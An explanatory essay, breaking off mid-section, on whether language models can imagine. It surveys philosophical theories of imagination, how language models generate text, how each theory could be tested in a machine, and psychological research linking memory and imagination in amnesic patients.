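# Whether current language models have imagination, and how to test for it

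## What imagination is, and how a language model produces text

Imagination, in its broadest sense, is the ability to have in mind something that is not present, such as a holiday next summer, a unicorn or the view from a neighbour's window. Philosophers and psychologists have studied it mostly in humans, but in the 2020s they began to ask whether large language models have it. These are the computer systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and they answer questions, write stories and solve puzzles in ordinary language. Some of those puzzles begin with the word "imagine", and the models often solve them. Whether they imagine anything when they do so depends on what the word means and on what happens inside the system between question and answer.

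One such puzzle comes from *Artificial Phantasia* (McCarty and Morales, 2025). The solver imagines two lowercase letters "o" side by side, then pushes them together until they just touch. A third "o" goes on top, in the middle, and a lowercase "v" goes underneath, touching the figure at the centre. The solver then says what the result looks like. Good answers include "ice cream", "balloons" and "flower bouquet". The model's input and output are both text. On sixty puzzles of this kind, the best models scored higher on average than the human participants.

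A model could arrive at the reply "ice cream" in several ways, and the reply alone is not enough to tell which one it used. The model may have formed something like a picture and recognised it. It may have worked out in a more language-like way where each piece sits, three circles above a point, and matched that description to a cone with scoops. Or it may have ignored the arrangement and replied "ice cream" because circles and ice cream often occur together in what people write. McCarty and Morales think this last route is unlikely, since an enormous number of other things also consist of circles, and they lean towards the second.

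Human answers have the same limitation. Between 1 and 4 percent of people report no conscious mental imagery, a condition called aphantasia. McCarty and Morales point out that these people do almost as well as everyone else on many tasks that supposedly require imagery, and that they tend to report using verbal strategies. Millière and Buckner (2026) make the general point in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that performance on a task is evidence of competence, the underlying ability, but that further facts can overturn this evidence.

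### Three things the word can mean

A usable starting definition, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagination* (2011, revised January 2026), is that to imagine is to represent something "without aiming at things as they actually, presently, and subjectively are". Picturing a moon made of cheese departs from how things actually are, thinking ahead to next Tuesday's dinner departs from how they presently are, and working out how a kitchen looks to a toddler departs from how they subjectively are, from one's own point of view. Under this definition, imagining something doesn't require taking it to be so, as believing and perceiving do, or wishing for it, as desiring does.

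The word "aiming" is hard to apply to a machine. A novelist and a reporter may write the same sentence about a burning college, but only the reporter aims at the facts. A language model can produce that sentence in a story or in a news summary, and a reader can't tell from the sentence alone whether anything in the system distinguishes fiction from reporting.

The definition also covers many different things. Kendall Walton, whose *Mimesis as Make-Believe* (1990) shaped much of the modern discussion, went through a range of standard examples and then admitted that he could not say what they had in common. Philosophers have since proposed several theories, but a test first needs something more modest, a way to distinguish the things the word "imagination" covers. Neil Van Leeuwen's *Imagination and Action* distinguishes three senses of the word.

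Attitude imagining is taking something as fictional or supposed, without believing it. In Van Leeuwen's example, a person pretends that a sofa is a spaceship while still believing that it is in the living room and made of fabric, wood and cushioning. Van Leeuwen compares the two sets of thoughts to a factual map and a fictional map, which guide the game together. Other philosophers call attitude imagining propositional, cognitive or belief-like imagining.

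Imagistic imagining is thinking in mental images, whether or not one believes that what they show is real. In another of Van Leeuwen's examples, most people asked to imagine a tennis ball going over a net will visualise it. A person crossing a dark bedroom also visualises the armchair in order to avoid it, and fully believes that it is there. The claim that people can imagine without images is more controversial. A reader of *The Lord of the Rings* can imagine that elves live forever, but no mental image could show this because, as Van Leeuwen remarks, picturing an endless life would take too long. Aristotle, Descartes and Hume held that imagination always needs images, but most philosophers now allow that it can occur without them.

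Constructive imagining means building a representation piece by piece. In *Can AI imagine?*, Stuart describes a passer-by who sees a thirsty stray cat and considers adopting it. The passer-by pictures the cat in the bath, then meowing happily, then being shown to an excited family on a video call. Constructive imagining can also happen without mental images. For example, the passer-by might ask whether the cat would have survived without help, and reason from the heat, the cat's fur and the chance of finding clean water nearby.

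One episode can be imagining in all three senses, and the ice-cream puzzle encourages all three. A correct answer is fair evidence that the solver put the pieces together somehow, weaker evidence that the solver used imagery, and almost no evidence of attitude imagining, since nothing in the puzzle would lead anyone to believe that the figure exists.

### Quarantining and mental imagery

Attitude imagining differs from belief largely in its consequences. The philosopher Tamar Szabó Gendler uses "quarantining" to mean keeping what one imagines from being treated as true of the actual world. For example, children who "spill" pretend tea do not expect a wet table, and a person who imagines winning the lottery does not expect the money to appear at the cash machine.

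People can reason about imagined content while quarantining it from their beliefs about the real world. In an experiment by the psychologist Alan Leslie, children joined a pretend tea party with empty cups, and one of the cups tipped over. The children then treated that cup as empty and the others as full, although all were empty. They used ordinary inference within the game but did not apply its conclusions to the real cups. Quarantining can also be incomplete, as when someone who has imagined a monster in the closet hesitates to open the door. For a language model, the corresponding question is whether a premise it accepted for a story affects its later answers about the real world. A test that required perfect separation would hold the model to a standard that people do not meet.

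*Mental Imagery*, Bence Nanay's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, follows current psychology in defining mental imagery as perceptual representation that sensory input does not directly trigger. The standard example is closing one's eyes and visualising an apple. Imagery differs from imagination, which is typically voluntary, because it can also occur unbidden, as with a tune stuck in one's head or a flashback to an unpleasant scene.

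Nineteenth-century psychologists defined imagery by how it feels. Under Nanay's definition, a person whose eyes are closed has imagery of a triangle if a brain scan shows their early visual areas representing one, whether or not they experience anything. A researcher can therefore look for imagery in a machine without first settling whether it is conscious. But the definition still requires the representation to be perceptual, and it is unclear what would count as perceptual in a system that has only processed text.

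A picture of a red apple on a green table and the sentence "there is a red apple on a green table" have much the same content but different formats. The picture's format is pictorial, meaning that many of its parts show part of the scene. The sentence's format is propositional, and very few of its parts do this. Psychologists and philosophers argued through the 1980s over which format human imagery uses, and the letter puzzles are based on an experiment from that period.

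### Imagination and creativity

Much of the public argument about machine imagination is really about creativity. Creativity is primarily a property of products, and people and processes are creative because of what they produce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) reports that most psychologists who define it require a product to be new and valuable, and that the philosopher Margaret Boden also requires it to be surprising. For Boden, a product can count as new if it is new to its maker. Newton's calculus was creative even though Leibniz also invented it, because Newton did not copy it.

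Unlike creativity, imagining doesn't have to produce anything new or valuable. A commuter who pictures tomorrow's train journey for the hundredth time is still imagining. It is harder to say whether creativity needs imagination. Kant thought that imagination is what makes a creative process creative. Most contemporary philosophers think it often helps but isn't necessary, though some disagree.

In *Creativity, Imagination, and Artificial Intelligence*, Langland-Hassan describes asking GPT-4 in late 2023 for a poem of about twelve lines on whether AI is genuinely creative. It produced three rhymed stanzas. Langland-Hassan did not think they were great art, but did think they were strong initial evidence of creativity in the everyday sense in which we call an ordinary adult creative. That reading is reasonable, but it leaves open whether GPT-4 supposed anything, pictured anything or built up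 a scene while writing the poem.

Technical work does not always distinguish imagination from creativity. *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 79 models and defined imagination as "the capacity to produce novel and appropriate content", which is almost exactly the psychologists' definition of creativity. Some of its tasks come closer to imagining, such as extending a counterfactual situation while respecting cause and effect. The overall score, however, measures only the quality of the output.

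### How a language model produces text

A language model is an artificial neural network, which consists of many layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable factors, the weights, adds up the results, transforms the sum and passes it on. Nobody writes the rules that such a network follows. As Millière and Buckner explain, developers instead train it on an enormous body of text, often trillions of words from websites, books and other sources, with the task of predicting what comes next. The text comes in tokens, which are whole words or parts of words. For each position *i* the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the tokens before it:

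P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

After "To be or not to", a well-trained model gives "be" a high probability. During pretraining, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights to improve poor predictions, over millions or billions of examples. The pretrained model continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then train it further on sample conversations and on people's rankings of its replies, a stage called posttraining. After that, ordinary conversations do not change the weights.

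Many models also take in images. McCarty and Morales describe a common design, drawing on published open models, in which a second network converts a picture into the same kind of numbers that the model uses for words. Developers then train the two networks together, often on mixed text and pictures. A model trained this way may draw on information from pictures even when the question contains only words, while a model trained only on text has no information about shapes beyond what others have written. Leading companies rarely publish their designs, so outsiders often cannot tell how much training on pictures contributed to a given success.

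The model turns each token of a question into a list of numbers, and each layer then revises those numbers using the surrounding tokens. For example, the numbers for "it" in "The student chose the class because it was easy" come to carry information about "class". The numbers the network computes as it processes text are its activations. The weights are the same in every conversation, but the activations depend on the text. If a model represents the three circles and the "v" anywhere while it solves the puzzle, it does so in its activations or in words it has already produced.

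The last layer gives a probability for each possible next token. The system picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until the answer is complete. The choice is usually partly random, so the same question can get different answers on different runs, and a single good answer is only one sample of the answers the model could give.

Many newer models produce working text, called reasoning tokens, before they answer. Later tokens can build on this text as they can on any other. For instance, a model might write that the figure now has two circles below and one above, then work out the next step from that description. McCarty and Morales found that GPT-5 solved their puzzles much better at the highest reasoning setting than at the lowest. At least some of the construction therefore seems to take place in written language.

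A model's context is all the text available to it in a session: the developer's instructions, the user's messages, and the model's own replies and reasoning tokens. The model has no other record of the session. Everything else that shapes its answer comes from its weights, except for notes that some products carry over from earlier sessions.

Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a language model cannot imagine because it only predicts the next token. The task used to train a system does not fully describe what the system does, and posttraining optimises the model for other things. Language models also do more than paste together stored sentences. Langland-Hassan argues that GPT-4 contains no saved text at all, only statistical relationships among words. That goes slightly too far, since models do memorise some passages word for word. But, as Millière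 and Buckner note, their capacity for memorising is limited, and they also produce text that appears nowhere in their training data.

A model may still pass a test because its training data contained the items or their answers, which researchers call contamination, or because it exploits a superficial pattern that correlates with the right answers. Models that pass a test sometimes fail when researchers make trivial changes to its wording. One remedy is to write new items, as McCarty and Morales did for 48 of their 60 puzzles. Another is intervention, which means changing a model's activations to see whether its behaviour changes. Millière and Buckner cite an experiment in which erasing information about singular and plural from the activations made a model worse at matching verbs to their subjects. This is good evidence that the model had been using the information, which finding it in the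 activations would not have shown.

In December 2026, "current language models" mainly means Claude Fable 5.2 from Anthropic, GPT-6.2 Astra from OpenAI, Gemini 4 from Google, and the best open-weight models, which are mostly Chinese and whose weights anyone can download. Published experiments cover older models. The newest one that McCarty and Morales tested is Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025. If an older model succeeded at a task, that is a reason to expect its successors to succeed too, but newer models may also succeed where older ones failed. Outside researchers can freely inspect and change the activations of open-weight models, but these models did worst on the letter puzzles. For the models that gave the most impressive answers, outside researchers have little evidence besides the answers themselves.

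## Choosing which sense of imagination to test

A test for imagination needs a condition that a model can meet or fail. Separating attitude, imagistic and constructive imagining narrows the question, but it only sorts the things that people call imagination. The condition has to come from a theory of what must happen in a system for it to count as imagining. Philosophers have proposed several such theories, and their conditions differ enough that one model could meet some and fail others.

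### Why no single definition will do

Kendall Walton could not say what all imaginings have in common, but he thought an intuitive understanding of imagining was enough to go on with (quoted in Stein 2024, *Taking the Heterogeneity (and Unity) of Imagination Seriously*). It was enough for his purposes because he was writing about people who look at paintings and read novels, and nobody doubts that such people imagine. People have conflicting intuitions about whether language models imagine, so a tester can't rely on intuition.

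The opposite approach is to gather everything that researchers have called imagination. In *Defining imagination*, Vieten, Eitzen and colleagues (2026) reviewed 180 sources from psychology, neuroscience, philosophy and neighbouring fields and listed 60 "dimensions", or named aspects or expressions of imagination. They sorted these into overlapping cognitive-narrative, sensory-motor and social-emotional domains. The list includes counterfactual thinking, mental rotation, pretend play, dreaming, false memory and imagined smells. Language models routinely do something like hypothetical reasoning, but it is hard to say what would count as dreaming in a language model.

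The number 60 is somewhat arbitrary, because the team prioritised breadth over how common or well supported each item was, and some items are closely related, such as "visual imagery" and "visual imagination". A model's average score across all 60 would mean very little.

Vieten and colleagues also tried to place imagination on a map beside memory, belief and problem-solving, and every attempt failed. They concluded that other mental processes use imagination when they have to go beyond what a person perceives or already knows, and that it is not a separate faculty. Their criterion is that imagination generates content that neither the input nor stored information fixes. This is hard to apply to a language model. Almost any new sentence qualifies on a loose reading, since neither the prompt nor the training data contains it. On a strict reading, almost nothing does, because the prompt, the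 weights and some random choices together determine every word. A strict enough reading would also rule out human imagination if brains obey physical laws.

In *The Heterogeneity of the Imagination*, Amy Kind examined four jobs that philosophers give to imagination: understanding other minds, pretending, engaging with fiction and working out what is possible. She concluded that no single mental activity could do all four. Stein accepts this variety but thinks the activities are related. Aristotle and Hegel each described a similar range of activities as a connected series, without giving them a single definition. If that is right, a model's success in one sense of imagining is a reason to look for others, but does not show that the model has them.

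### What each theory requires of a machine

Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft, in *Recreative Minds* (2002), treat imagination as a capacity to recreate other mental states. Visualising the Statue of Liberty simulates seeing it, and imagining being in New York simulates believing that one is there. On this view, a machine would need both a state that works like belief or perception and a copy of that state that works the same way in some respects but lacks its usual causes and effects.

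For attitude imagining, the model should reason from a story's premises much as it reasons from facts, without treating them as facts. In *Imagination and Creative Thinking*, Kind uses the example of two girls pretending that a playground is full of pirates to show how imagining differs from believing. The girls do not call the police, and they are unlikely to be terrified. They can start imagining at will, which nobody can do with a belief, and they can continue even though they know there are no pirates. Most of this applies to a model, so one that can send email should not alert the coastguard because of a pirate story. It should take up the premise on request, and keep to it within the story after the user points out that it is false. Fear is less useful as evidence, because there is no agreed way to measure it in a model.

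Under this theory, imagistic imagining requires some form of perception to recreate. A model trained only on text seems to have none, but a model that also takes in pictures might be capable of it. Currie and Ravenscroft also propose an imaginative counterpart of desire, but a test can leave it out. Kind doubts that it exists, because the girls' real desire to act like pirates explains their behaviour well enough.

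Kind argues that imagination is a skill. *The Skill of Imagination* lists three central features of a skill: people do it more or less well, they have intentional control over it, and they improve with practice. The film *Amadeus* illustrates the first, when Salieri struggles to follow Mozart's dictation because he cannot hear the music in his head as well as Mozart can. Control need not be perfect. A boy who has played at monsters all afternoon may be unable to stop picturing one at bedtime, but good skiers sometimes lose control too, and skiing is still a skill. Kind thinks these features fit imagistic imagining best, and is less sure that anyone can be good or bad at attitude imagining.

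One objection is that nobody can see what another person imagines, so nobody can correct it. In response, Kind proposed exercises that allow feedback, but did not test them. A trainee could judge whether two drawings show the same object from different angles, and learn after each pair whether the answer was right. Or a trainer could describe a monster from a picture book, ask the trainee to draw it, and compare the drawing with the book's illustration. In *Imagination as a skill*, Blomkvist (2022) agreed with Kind's conclusion but found that it lacked robust evidence, and used mental rotation experiments as evidence of practice and developmental experiments as evidence of control.

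Both exercises would suit a model that can produce pictures. For a language model, "practice" can mean either further training or examples and corrections during a conversation. In either case, the improvement has to carry over to new items, because otherwise the model may just have learned the answers.

Kind's features also don't distinguish imagining from other skills. They separate skills from things like blinking, so juggling and mental arithmetic have them too. If a model gets better at the letter puzzles with practice, it has a skill, but we would need another theory to explain why that skill is imagining.

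Peter Langland-Hassan's *Explaining Imagination* (2020) starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's remark that a recipe for a cake cannot list a cake as an ingredient. Langland-Hassan thinks other theories break this rule because they still treat imagination as a basic state of its own, even though they compare it with belief or perception. Langland-Hassan's alternative, summarised in *Book Symposium* (2021), is that imagining consists of ordinary states, such as beliefs, desires and intentions, put to certain uses. The account covers attitude imagining, which Langland-Hassan defines as rich, elaborated thought about the unreal or the possible that is "epistemically safe", meaning that, unlike a delusion, it does not tend to leave the thinker worse informed.

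Langland-Hassan does not claim that imagining something is the same as believing it. Suspecting that it will rain may just be believing that rain is fairly likely, so a suspicion can consist of a belief with slightly different content. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's parallel examples, believing that the fictional Harry Potter studies at Hogwarts is one way of imagining that he does, and wanting to be rich and famous is a way of imagining that one is.

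This is a fairly easy standard for a machine to meet, since it requires no special imaginative state. The model must represent what is true in a story or merely possible, build on it at some length, and keep its information about the actual world intact. People who doubt that models have beliefs will doubt that any model can do this, but their objection is about belief rather than imagination.

Alon Chasid's *On the Irreducibility of Attitudinal Imagining* (2025) argues that the reduction fails for spontaneous imaginings and for imaginings in response to fiction. Chasid holds that imagining is a distinct attitude that lets people conjure up scenarios without the restrictions that govern beliefs and desires. For instance, a daydream about Hamlet doesn't have to fit the play the way a belief about its plot does.

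The dispute affects how much evidence a tester needs. On Langland-Hassan's view, a model that keeps track of what is true in a story and elaborates on it is already imagining. On Chasid's, the tester would also need evidence of some further attitude, because a system that only keeps good records about the story might behave the same way.

Nicholas Wiltsher (2023) locates imagination in how a mind moves from one state to the next, and the states can be ordinary beliefs and desires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of this view, the steps in inference should preserve truth or follow the evidence. Imagination involves a different kind of step, and Wiltsher compares its effect on other mental states to that of a lens, which can magnify, clarify or distort. The theory fits constructive imagining best. *Towards a dual process epistemology of imagination* (Stuart 2019)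 treats imagination as an ability and each use of it as a process. On that view, Kind's and Wiltsher's accounts need not conflict.

A machine would meet Wiltsher's condition if a request to imagine changed how it got from one thought to the next, not only what it thought about. Given a short report about an empty house, a model that is inferring should stay close to what the report supports, while one that is imagining might build the story around a creaking stair. Reasoning tokens may show some of the steps in between. But "lens" is a metaphor, and it leaves open which changes count.

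In *Against imagination*, Bence Nanay argues for dropping the concept of imagination altogether. Nanay compares "imagination" with "lily", a word that is useful in conversation but does not match any group that biologists recognise. Everyday language developed to help people communicate, so its words for the mind may not match the mind's real parts. Nanay argues that mental imagery, a technical concept with solid experimental backing, can explain everything that imagination is used to explain.

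This succeeds only if every kind of imagining involves imagery, even imagining that Paris is the capital of Italy, which seems to need only words. Nanay's evidence comes from research on language. When people hear a description, their early sensory areas become active, and a verbal label affects shape recognition in less than 100 milliseconds, which Nanay argues is too fast for a signal to have reached higher brain areas and returned. Concrete words like "homeowner" are also easier to remember than abstract ones like "homology", and psychologists have explained this by the images that concrete words evoke.

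Nanay then distinguishes imagining from supposing. A mathematician who supposes that *a* = *b* has finished supposing as soon as the thought is clear, while imagining takes time and adds detail. People can also suppose things they find hard to imagine, such as that a mother was right to kill her baby for being a girl. Nanay argues that the added detail must come from imagery and cannot consist only of further propositions, because a proof by contradiction also adds one proposition after another to a supposition.

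This is the weakest step. A proof derives what follows from its supposition, but a storyteller adds details that do not follow from anything, such as a bad café opposite the Italian parliament in Paris. Language models add such details easily, and doing so does not obviously require images. Nanay could reply that this does not explain why people resist imagining some things they can suppose.

Nanay's evidence is also about human brains, which learn to see long before they learn to read. A model trained only on text has no visual areas for words to activate. On Nanay's account, such a model could suppose things but not imagine them, however rich its stories, unless its activations contained something perceptual.

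| Theory | Condition for a machine | Observable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Currie and Ravenscroft: imagination recreates other mental states | It has states that work like belief or perception, and can form copies that support similar inferences without the usual effects | It reasons from a story's premises as it does from facts, but takes no real action because of them. For imagery, described things and seen things produce similar activations |
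| Kind: imagination is a skill | It does the task more or less well, controls what it imagines, and improves with practice | Scores rise after feedback, including on new items. It can change, keep or drop an imagined scene on request |
| Langland-Hassan: imagination consists of beliefs, desires and intentions | It thinks at length about what is fictional or possible without accepting it as fact | It develops a premise consistently, separates what is true in the story from what is true in fact, and gives the same factual answers afterwards |
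| Wiltsher: imagination is a process | It moves between states in ways that differ from inference | Starting from the same facts, it takes reliably different steps when asked to imagine than when asked to infer |
| Nanay: study mental imagery instead | It has perceptual representations that no matching input caused | Its activations carry perceptual information about things it has only read about, and its answers depend on that information |

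Suppose a model trained only on text writes a long, consistent ghost story and then, when asked, denies that ghosts exist. It comes close to meeting Langland-Hassan's condition but gives no evidence of meeting Nanay's. Reporting that the model "passed a test of imagination" would hide this difference, so researchers have to state which theory they tested as well as which sense of imagination.

Attitude imagining is the best sense to test first. Failure is easy to recognise, because the model treats parts of the story as true in its factual answers or actions. The theories that cover attitude imagining predict much the same behaviour, and researchers can look for that behaviour in models whose activations they cannot inspect. Imagistic imagining rests on a better scientific concept, but behaviour alone is poor evidence for it. Constructive imagining is the least informative on its own, because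 a system that plans a route or lays out a timetable also builds a representation piece by piece.

### Whether the disagreement can ever end

Stuart thinks that people will never agree on whether AI can imagine, even if they agree on their definitions. Stuart draws on the philosopher W. B. Gallie's idea of an essentially contested concept. Art and democracy are possible examples. People disagree about which of such a concept's many parts matter most, but they do not want to split it up, because it is organised around clear examples and draws attention to achievements they care about.

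Checking AI against every definition in turn would probably not resolve this. In Stuart's account, an optimist can easily find matches, such as image generators that fill in missing parts of a scene and DreamerV3, a game-playing program that tries out possible moves before choosing one. A pessimist will answer that real imagination also needs intentionality, agency and contact with the world, and will not be impressed when the optimist points to functional equivalents. Stuart suspects that pessimists see imagination as part of what makes humans special, and therefore care less about descriptive features such as quarantining than about evaluative ones such as spontaneity and responsibility.

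Stuart claims that agreeing on definitions would not end this argument, because everyone has their own conception of imagination, and it affects how they interpret all the others. Two people could accept the same definition and still disagree about whether a particular system satisfied it. They would stop disagreeing only if what they cared about changed.

This is a good argument against any test that claims to show, without qualification, that a model has imagination, but it is much weaker against a test of one condition. People who disagree about what real democracy is can still agree that a country held an election and that the losing party left office. Similarly, an optimist and a pessimist can both count how often a model gets the capital of Italy wrong after writing a story in which the capital is Paris.

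Stuart could reply that the argument will start again as soon as someone calls the result "quarantining", because the pessimist will say that the model only behaves as if it kept fact and fiction apart. This is a problem for conditions that use phrases like "taking something as fictional", because their wording is open to the same dispute. A tester can reduce the problem by stating in advance which observations will count. People can still ask whether those observations capture the intended sense, but that is an ordinary question of test validity, which further evidence can help answer.

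The narrower senses are probably also less contested than the word itself, since "imaginative" is a compliment and having a tune stuck in your head is not. Research on humans gives some support to using narrow definitions. The systematic review *Imagination and the creative process* (2026) reports that researchers who tied their definition to a particular field or instrument could identify specific facets of imagination.

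A test can't settle how much a positive result matters. Two people may agree that a model keeps the made-up events in its stories separate from what it treats as fact, and still disagree about whether it has what they value in human imagination. Stuart thinks this disagreement is useful because it makes people examine what they value and why.

### The objection from consciousness

Some sceptics would accept all of a model's results and still deny that it imagines, because they think it isn't conscious. The writer and neuroscientist Erik Hoel made a similar argument about art in 2022. According to Langland-Hassan, Hoel compares appreciating AI products to seeing faces in rocks. Hoel thinks that what an AI system produces has no meaning, like the shapes carved by wind and rain, because nothing conscious made it. A human sculptor is conscious and so can express something in a statue.

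Langland-Hassan takes this as an objection to AI creativity in general and answers it in two ways. First, it is unclear how anyone knows that AI systems are not conscious. Second, creativity may not need consciousness. The songwriter Paul Simon says he tries not to think about what a song should say, because his conscious mind gives him only predictable lines. The music producer Rick Rubin likewise advises artists to find ways to reach their subconscious.

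These reports are good evidence that artists often do not consciously direct the process that gives them a line. But Simon was conscious when the line arrived, and could hear it and decide whether to keep it, so his report is weak evidence about a system that may have no consciousness. It also relies on introspection, which, as Nanay points out, is an unreliable guide to what goes on in the mind. Even if creativity does not need consciousness, this matters for imagination only if creative work has to come from imagining.

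Philosophers have also asked whether imagining can be unconscious. Aristotle, Descartes, Hume, Husserl and Sartre all treated it as conscious. Kind (2021), in *Can imagination be unconscious?*, examines four recent arguments against this tradition and rejects them all. Kind points out that "conscious" can mean either that a person is aware of a state or that the state feels like something, and most of the arguments concern only awareness.

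The philosopher Jennifer Church makes one of these arguments using the example of a mother who searches her child's room while nobody else is at home, yet creeps around like a burglar. The mother neither believes nor consciously imagines that someone else is there, so Church concludes that she imagines it unconsciously. Kind thinks the mother may just be cautious, like people who lower their voices during confidential calls even when they believe the corridor is empty.

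Another comes from an example of Walton's. Fred daydreams about winning the lottery, using the money to fund a political career and retiring to the south of France. By the time he reaches his villa, he is no longer thinking about the lottery, but his win is still part of the daydream. A language model can do something similar, since the opening premise of a story stays in its context and can shape a scene that never mentions it. That would make the model like Fred in one respect, but it would not settle whether either of them is unconsciously imagining the background premise.

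Kind concludes only that nobody has yet given a good reason to believe in unconscious imagining, which does not show that imagining has to be conscious. Vieten and colleagues allow imagination outside awareness. They cite an experiment in which people chose one of two images to visualise, and brain activity predicted the content of the image up to 11 seconds before the choice. This suggests that conscious images have unconscious causes, which is not quite the same as an unconscious image. Nanay has more direct evidence, which is that at least some people with aphantasia have unconscious mental imagery.

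How much the objection matters therefore depends on the condition. Nanay's condition does not require consciousness, but Nanay also describes ordinary imagistic imagining as the voluntary and conscious use of imagery. A machine with unconscious imagery would have what Nanay wants scientists to study, but would lack imagistic imagining in the ordinary sense. Langland-Hassan's definition of attitude imagining does not mention consciousness. A tester can report that a model meets either condition, but someone who thinks all imagining is conscious will need further evidence that nothing in the table provides.

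### The objection from agency

Dustin Stokes and Elliot Paul (2021) think AI systems may lack agency. In the passages Langland-Hassan quotes, they point out that snowflakes and sand dunes can be new and beautiful, but water and wind are not creative because they are not agents responsible for what they produce. People use "creative" as a term of praise, and they do not praise accidents.

Langland-Hassan replies that AI systems may be agents. If a model has the minimal aim of doing what a user asks, it resembles an artist who works for a patron. Langland-Hassan also doubts that creativity needs intentional agency. Neil Young describes sitting down to write songs, stopping as soon as he starts to think, and starting again when an idea comes out of nowhere. His songs are not flukes, even if he does not produce them intentionally. Langland-Hassan compares him to a guitar tuned to an open chord,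 which sounds harmonious whenever someone strums it. In this comparison, training has tuned the network much as experience and genes have tuned Young.

The guitar comparison deals well with the point about accidents, because a good poem from a trained model is no more a fluke than the chord is. But it does not show that the model deserves credit, since we would normally credit the harmony to whoever tuned the guitar. Young also describes exercising a good deal of agency. He decides to sit down, notices when he is forcing it, stops, and starts again later. The only thing he does not control is where the ideas come from. A model that answers one request and stops does little of this, although a system that writes a draft, rejects it and tries again comes closer.

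Agency matters most for Kind's theory, which includes intentional control among the marks of a skill. A tester can check whether an imagined scene changes when the instructions change, but someone who denies that models have intentions will not accept this as control. Nanay's condition does not require agency, since mental imagery can be involuntary. It is less clear whether attitude imagining does. People often drift into daydreams without deciding to, so a single episode does not seem to require a decision. But the ability to imagine at all may still require being an agent, and the artists' reports do not rule this out, because all the artists are agents.

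Testers also have to decide whose imagination they want to measure. Lindberg (2025), in *AI: Artificial Imagination*, follows a line of thought from Kant to Derrida and accepts that generative AI may not imagine on its own, but suggests that imagination can take place in a well-made combination of humans and AI. If a user invents the premise, rejects three drafts and keeps the fourth, the finished story is evidence about the user and the model together. To learn about the model alone, a tester has to fix the instructions in advance and count every answer, including the bad ones.

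## Deciding what is tested when the system keeps no memory between sessions

Even when testers fix the instructions and count every answer, it is unclear what "the model" refers to. A popular chatbot holds many thousands of conversations at once, and unless the product stores notes, each one starts with no record of the others. If one conversation produces a vivid story about a burning college, a tester could credit the trained network, that single conversation, or the assistant character presented as the writer. Testers don't face this choice with people, because the same person learns to imagine, imagines something and remembers it the next day.

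Memory may also matter to imagining itself. Some patients who cannot remember their own past seem unable to imagine new situations. If imagining needs that kind of memory, a system that keeps no memory between sessions might not be able to imagine at all.

### Two accounts of what memory contributes

In 1985 the psychologist Endel Tulving reported the case of K.C., who had lost his episodic memory (memory of particular events one has lived through) after a traffic accident caused widespread brain damage. According to *Eliminating episodic memory?*, he also could not imagine possible future events. Another patient, H.M., became amnesic after surgery for epilepsy. When asked in 1992 what he would do the next day, he replied "whatever is beneficial", as Mullally and Maguire (2014) recount in *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future*. These cases suggest a link between memory and imagination,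 but K.C.'s injuries were too extensive to show which part of the brain mattered, and nobody published a formal study of H.M.'s imagination.

Daniel Schacter and Donna Rose Addis explain the link with the constructive episodic simulation hypothesis. On this view, people imagine future events by recombining details from their episodic memories. Someone looking forward to a birthday party might picture a new colleague in a garden they visited years ago. The review *Time in mind* adds that the hypothesis explains why memory is so prone to error, since a system that makes details easy to recombine is less suited to reproducing the past exactly.

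Hassabis and Maguire (2007) proposed a rival account, which they call scene construction. They think the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe on each side of the brain, contributes mainly by building spatially coherent scenes, with things in definite places around a point of view. Remembering a party, imagining one and finding the way to one all use such scenes, so damage to the hippocampus affects all three.

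If imagining recombines remembered episodes, a system without a personal past has none to recombine. If it depends on building scenes, general knowledge might supply the material, and the question is whether the system can arrange it coherently.

Brain scans did not decide between them. In 2007 two teams found that much the same network of regions was active when people remembered past events and when they imagined future ones. Schacter, Addis and colleagues (2012), in *The Future of Memory*, point out that the remembered events were all in the past and the imagined ones all in the future, so the overlap could concern either time or imagination. When Addis and others later asked people to imagine events that might have happened in the past, brain activity was nearly identical to that for imagined future events. The review carries extra weight because Hassabis also co-wrote it.

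### What amnesic patients can imagine

The main evidence for scene construction comes from *Patients with hippocampal amnesia cannot imagine new experiences* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2007). The study tested five amnesic men with damage to the hippocampus on both sides, and ten healthy men of similar age, education and IQ. An interviewer read out a short cue, such as lying on a white sandy beach in a tropical bay, and the participant described what he imagined in as much detail as he could. Seven cues were about ordinary places, including a museum, a pub and a market. The other three were about the participant's own future, such as a possible event over the next weekend. Participants were told not to retell any part of a real memory.

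The researchers combined several measures into a score for overall richness, from 0 to 60. The patients averaged 27.5 and the healthy men 45.1. Results for ordinary places and the participant's own future followed the same pattern. The patients mentioned fewer objects, sensations and thoughts, but they did especially badly on spatial measures. They scored 2.4 against 5.3 for statements about where things were. On an index of spatial coherence, based on participants' choices among statements such as "it was a collection of separate images", they averaged 0.1 against 3.7.

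Several patients noticed that their scenes were fragmented and described this as a difficulty. But they rated their sense of really being there at 3.5 out of 5 on average, close to the healthy men's 3.7. The two groups also gave similar ratings for the vividness of the scenes and the difficulty of the task. So a person's rating of an imagined scene's vividness may not reveal a large deficit in what they can describe.

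Hassabis and colleagues also checked for simpler explanations. A card on the desk reminded each participant of the cue. The patients did not repeat themselves, which they might have done if they kept forgetting what they had said. To see whether the problem was a shortage of ideas, the team gave one patient photographs, sounds and smells that fitted each scene, but his scores did not improve.

The study was small, however, and its main scorer knew who the patients were. A second scorer, who did not know, agreed closely but rated the descriptions of only two participants. One of the five patients, P01, imagined scenes as well as the healthy men did. His hippocampi had lost half their volume and he was severely amnesic, but a separate scan showed activity in the remaining tissue, which may explain how he managed. His case suggests that someone can imagine new scenes without being able to recall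 past ones.

Squire, van der Horst and colleagues (2010), in *Role of the hippocampus in remembering the past and imagining the future*, came to the opposite conclusion, that the ability to imagine future events does not depend on the hippocampus. They studied five patients with damage to the hippocampus on both sides and a sixth with large lesions in the surrounding region, and found that the patients could imagine future events normally.

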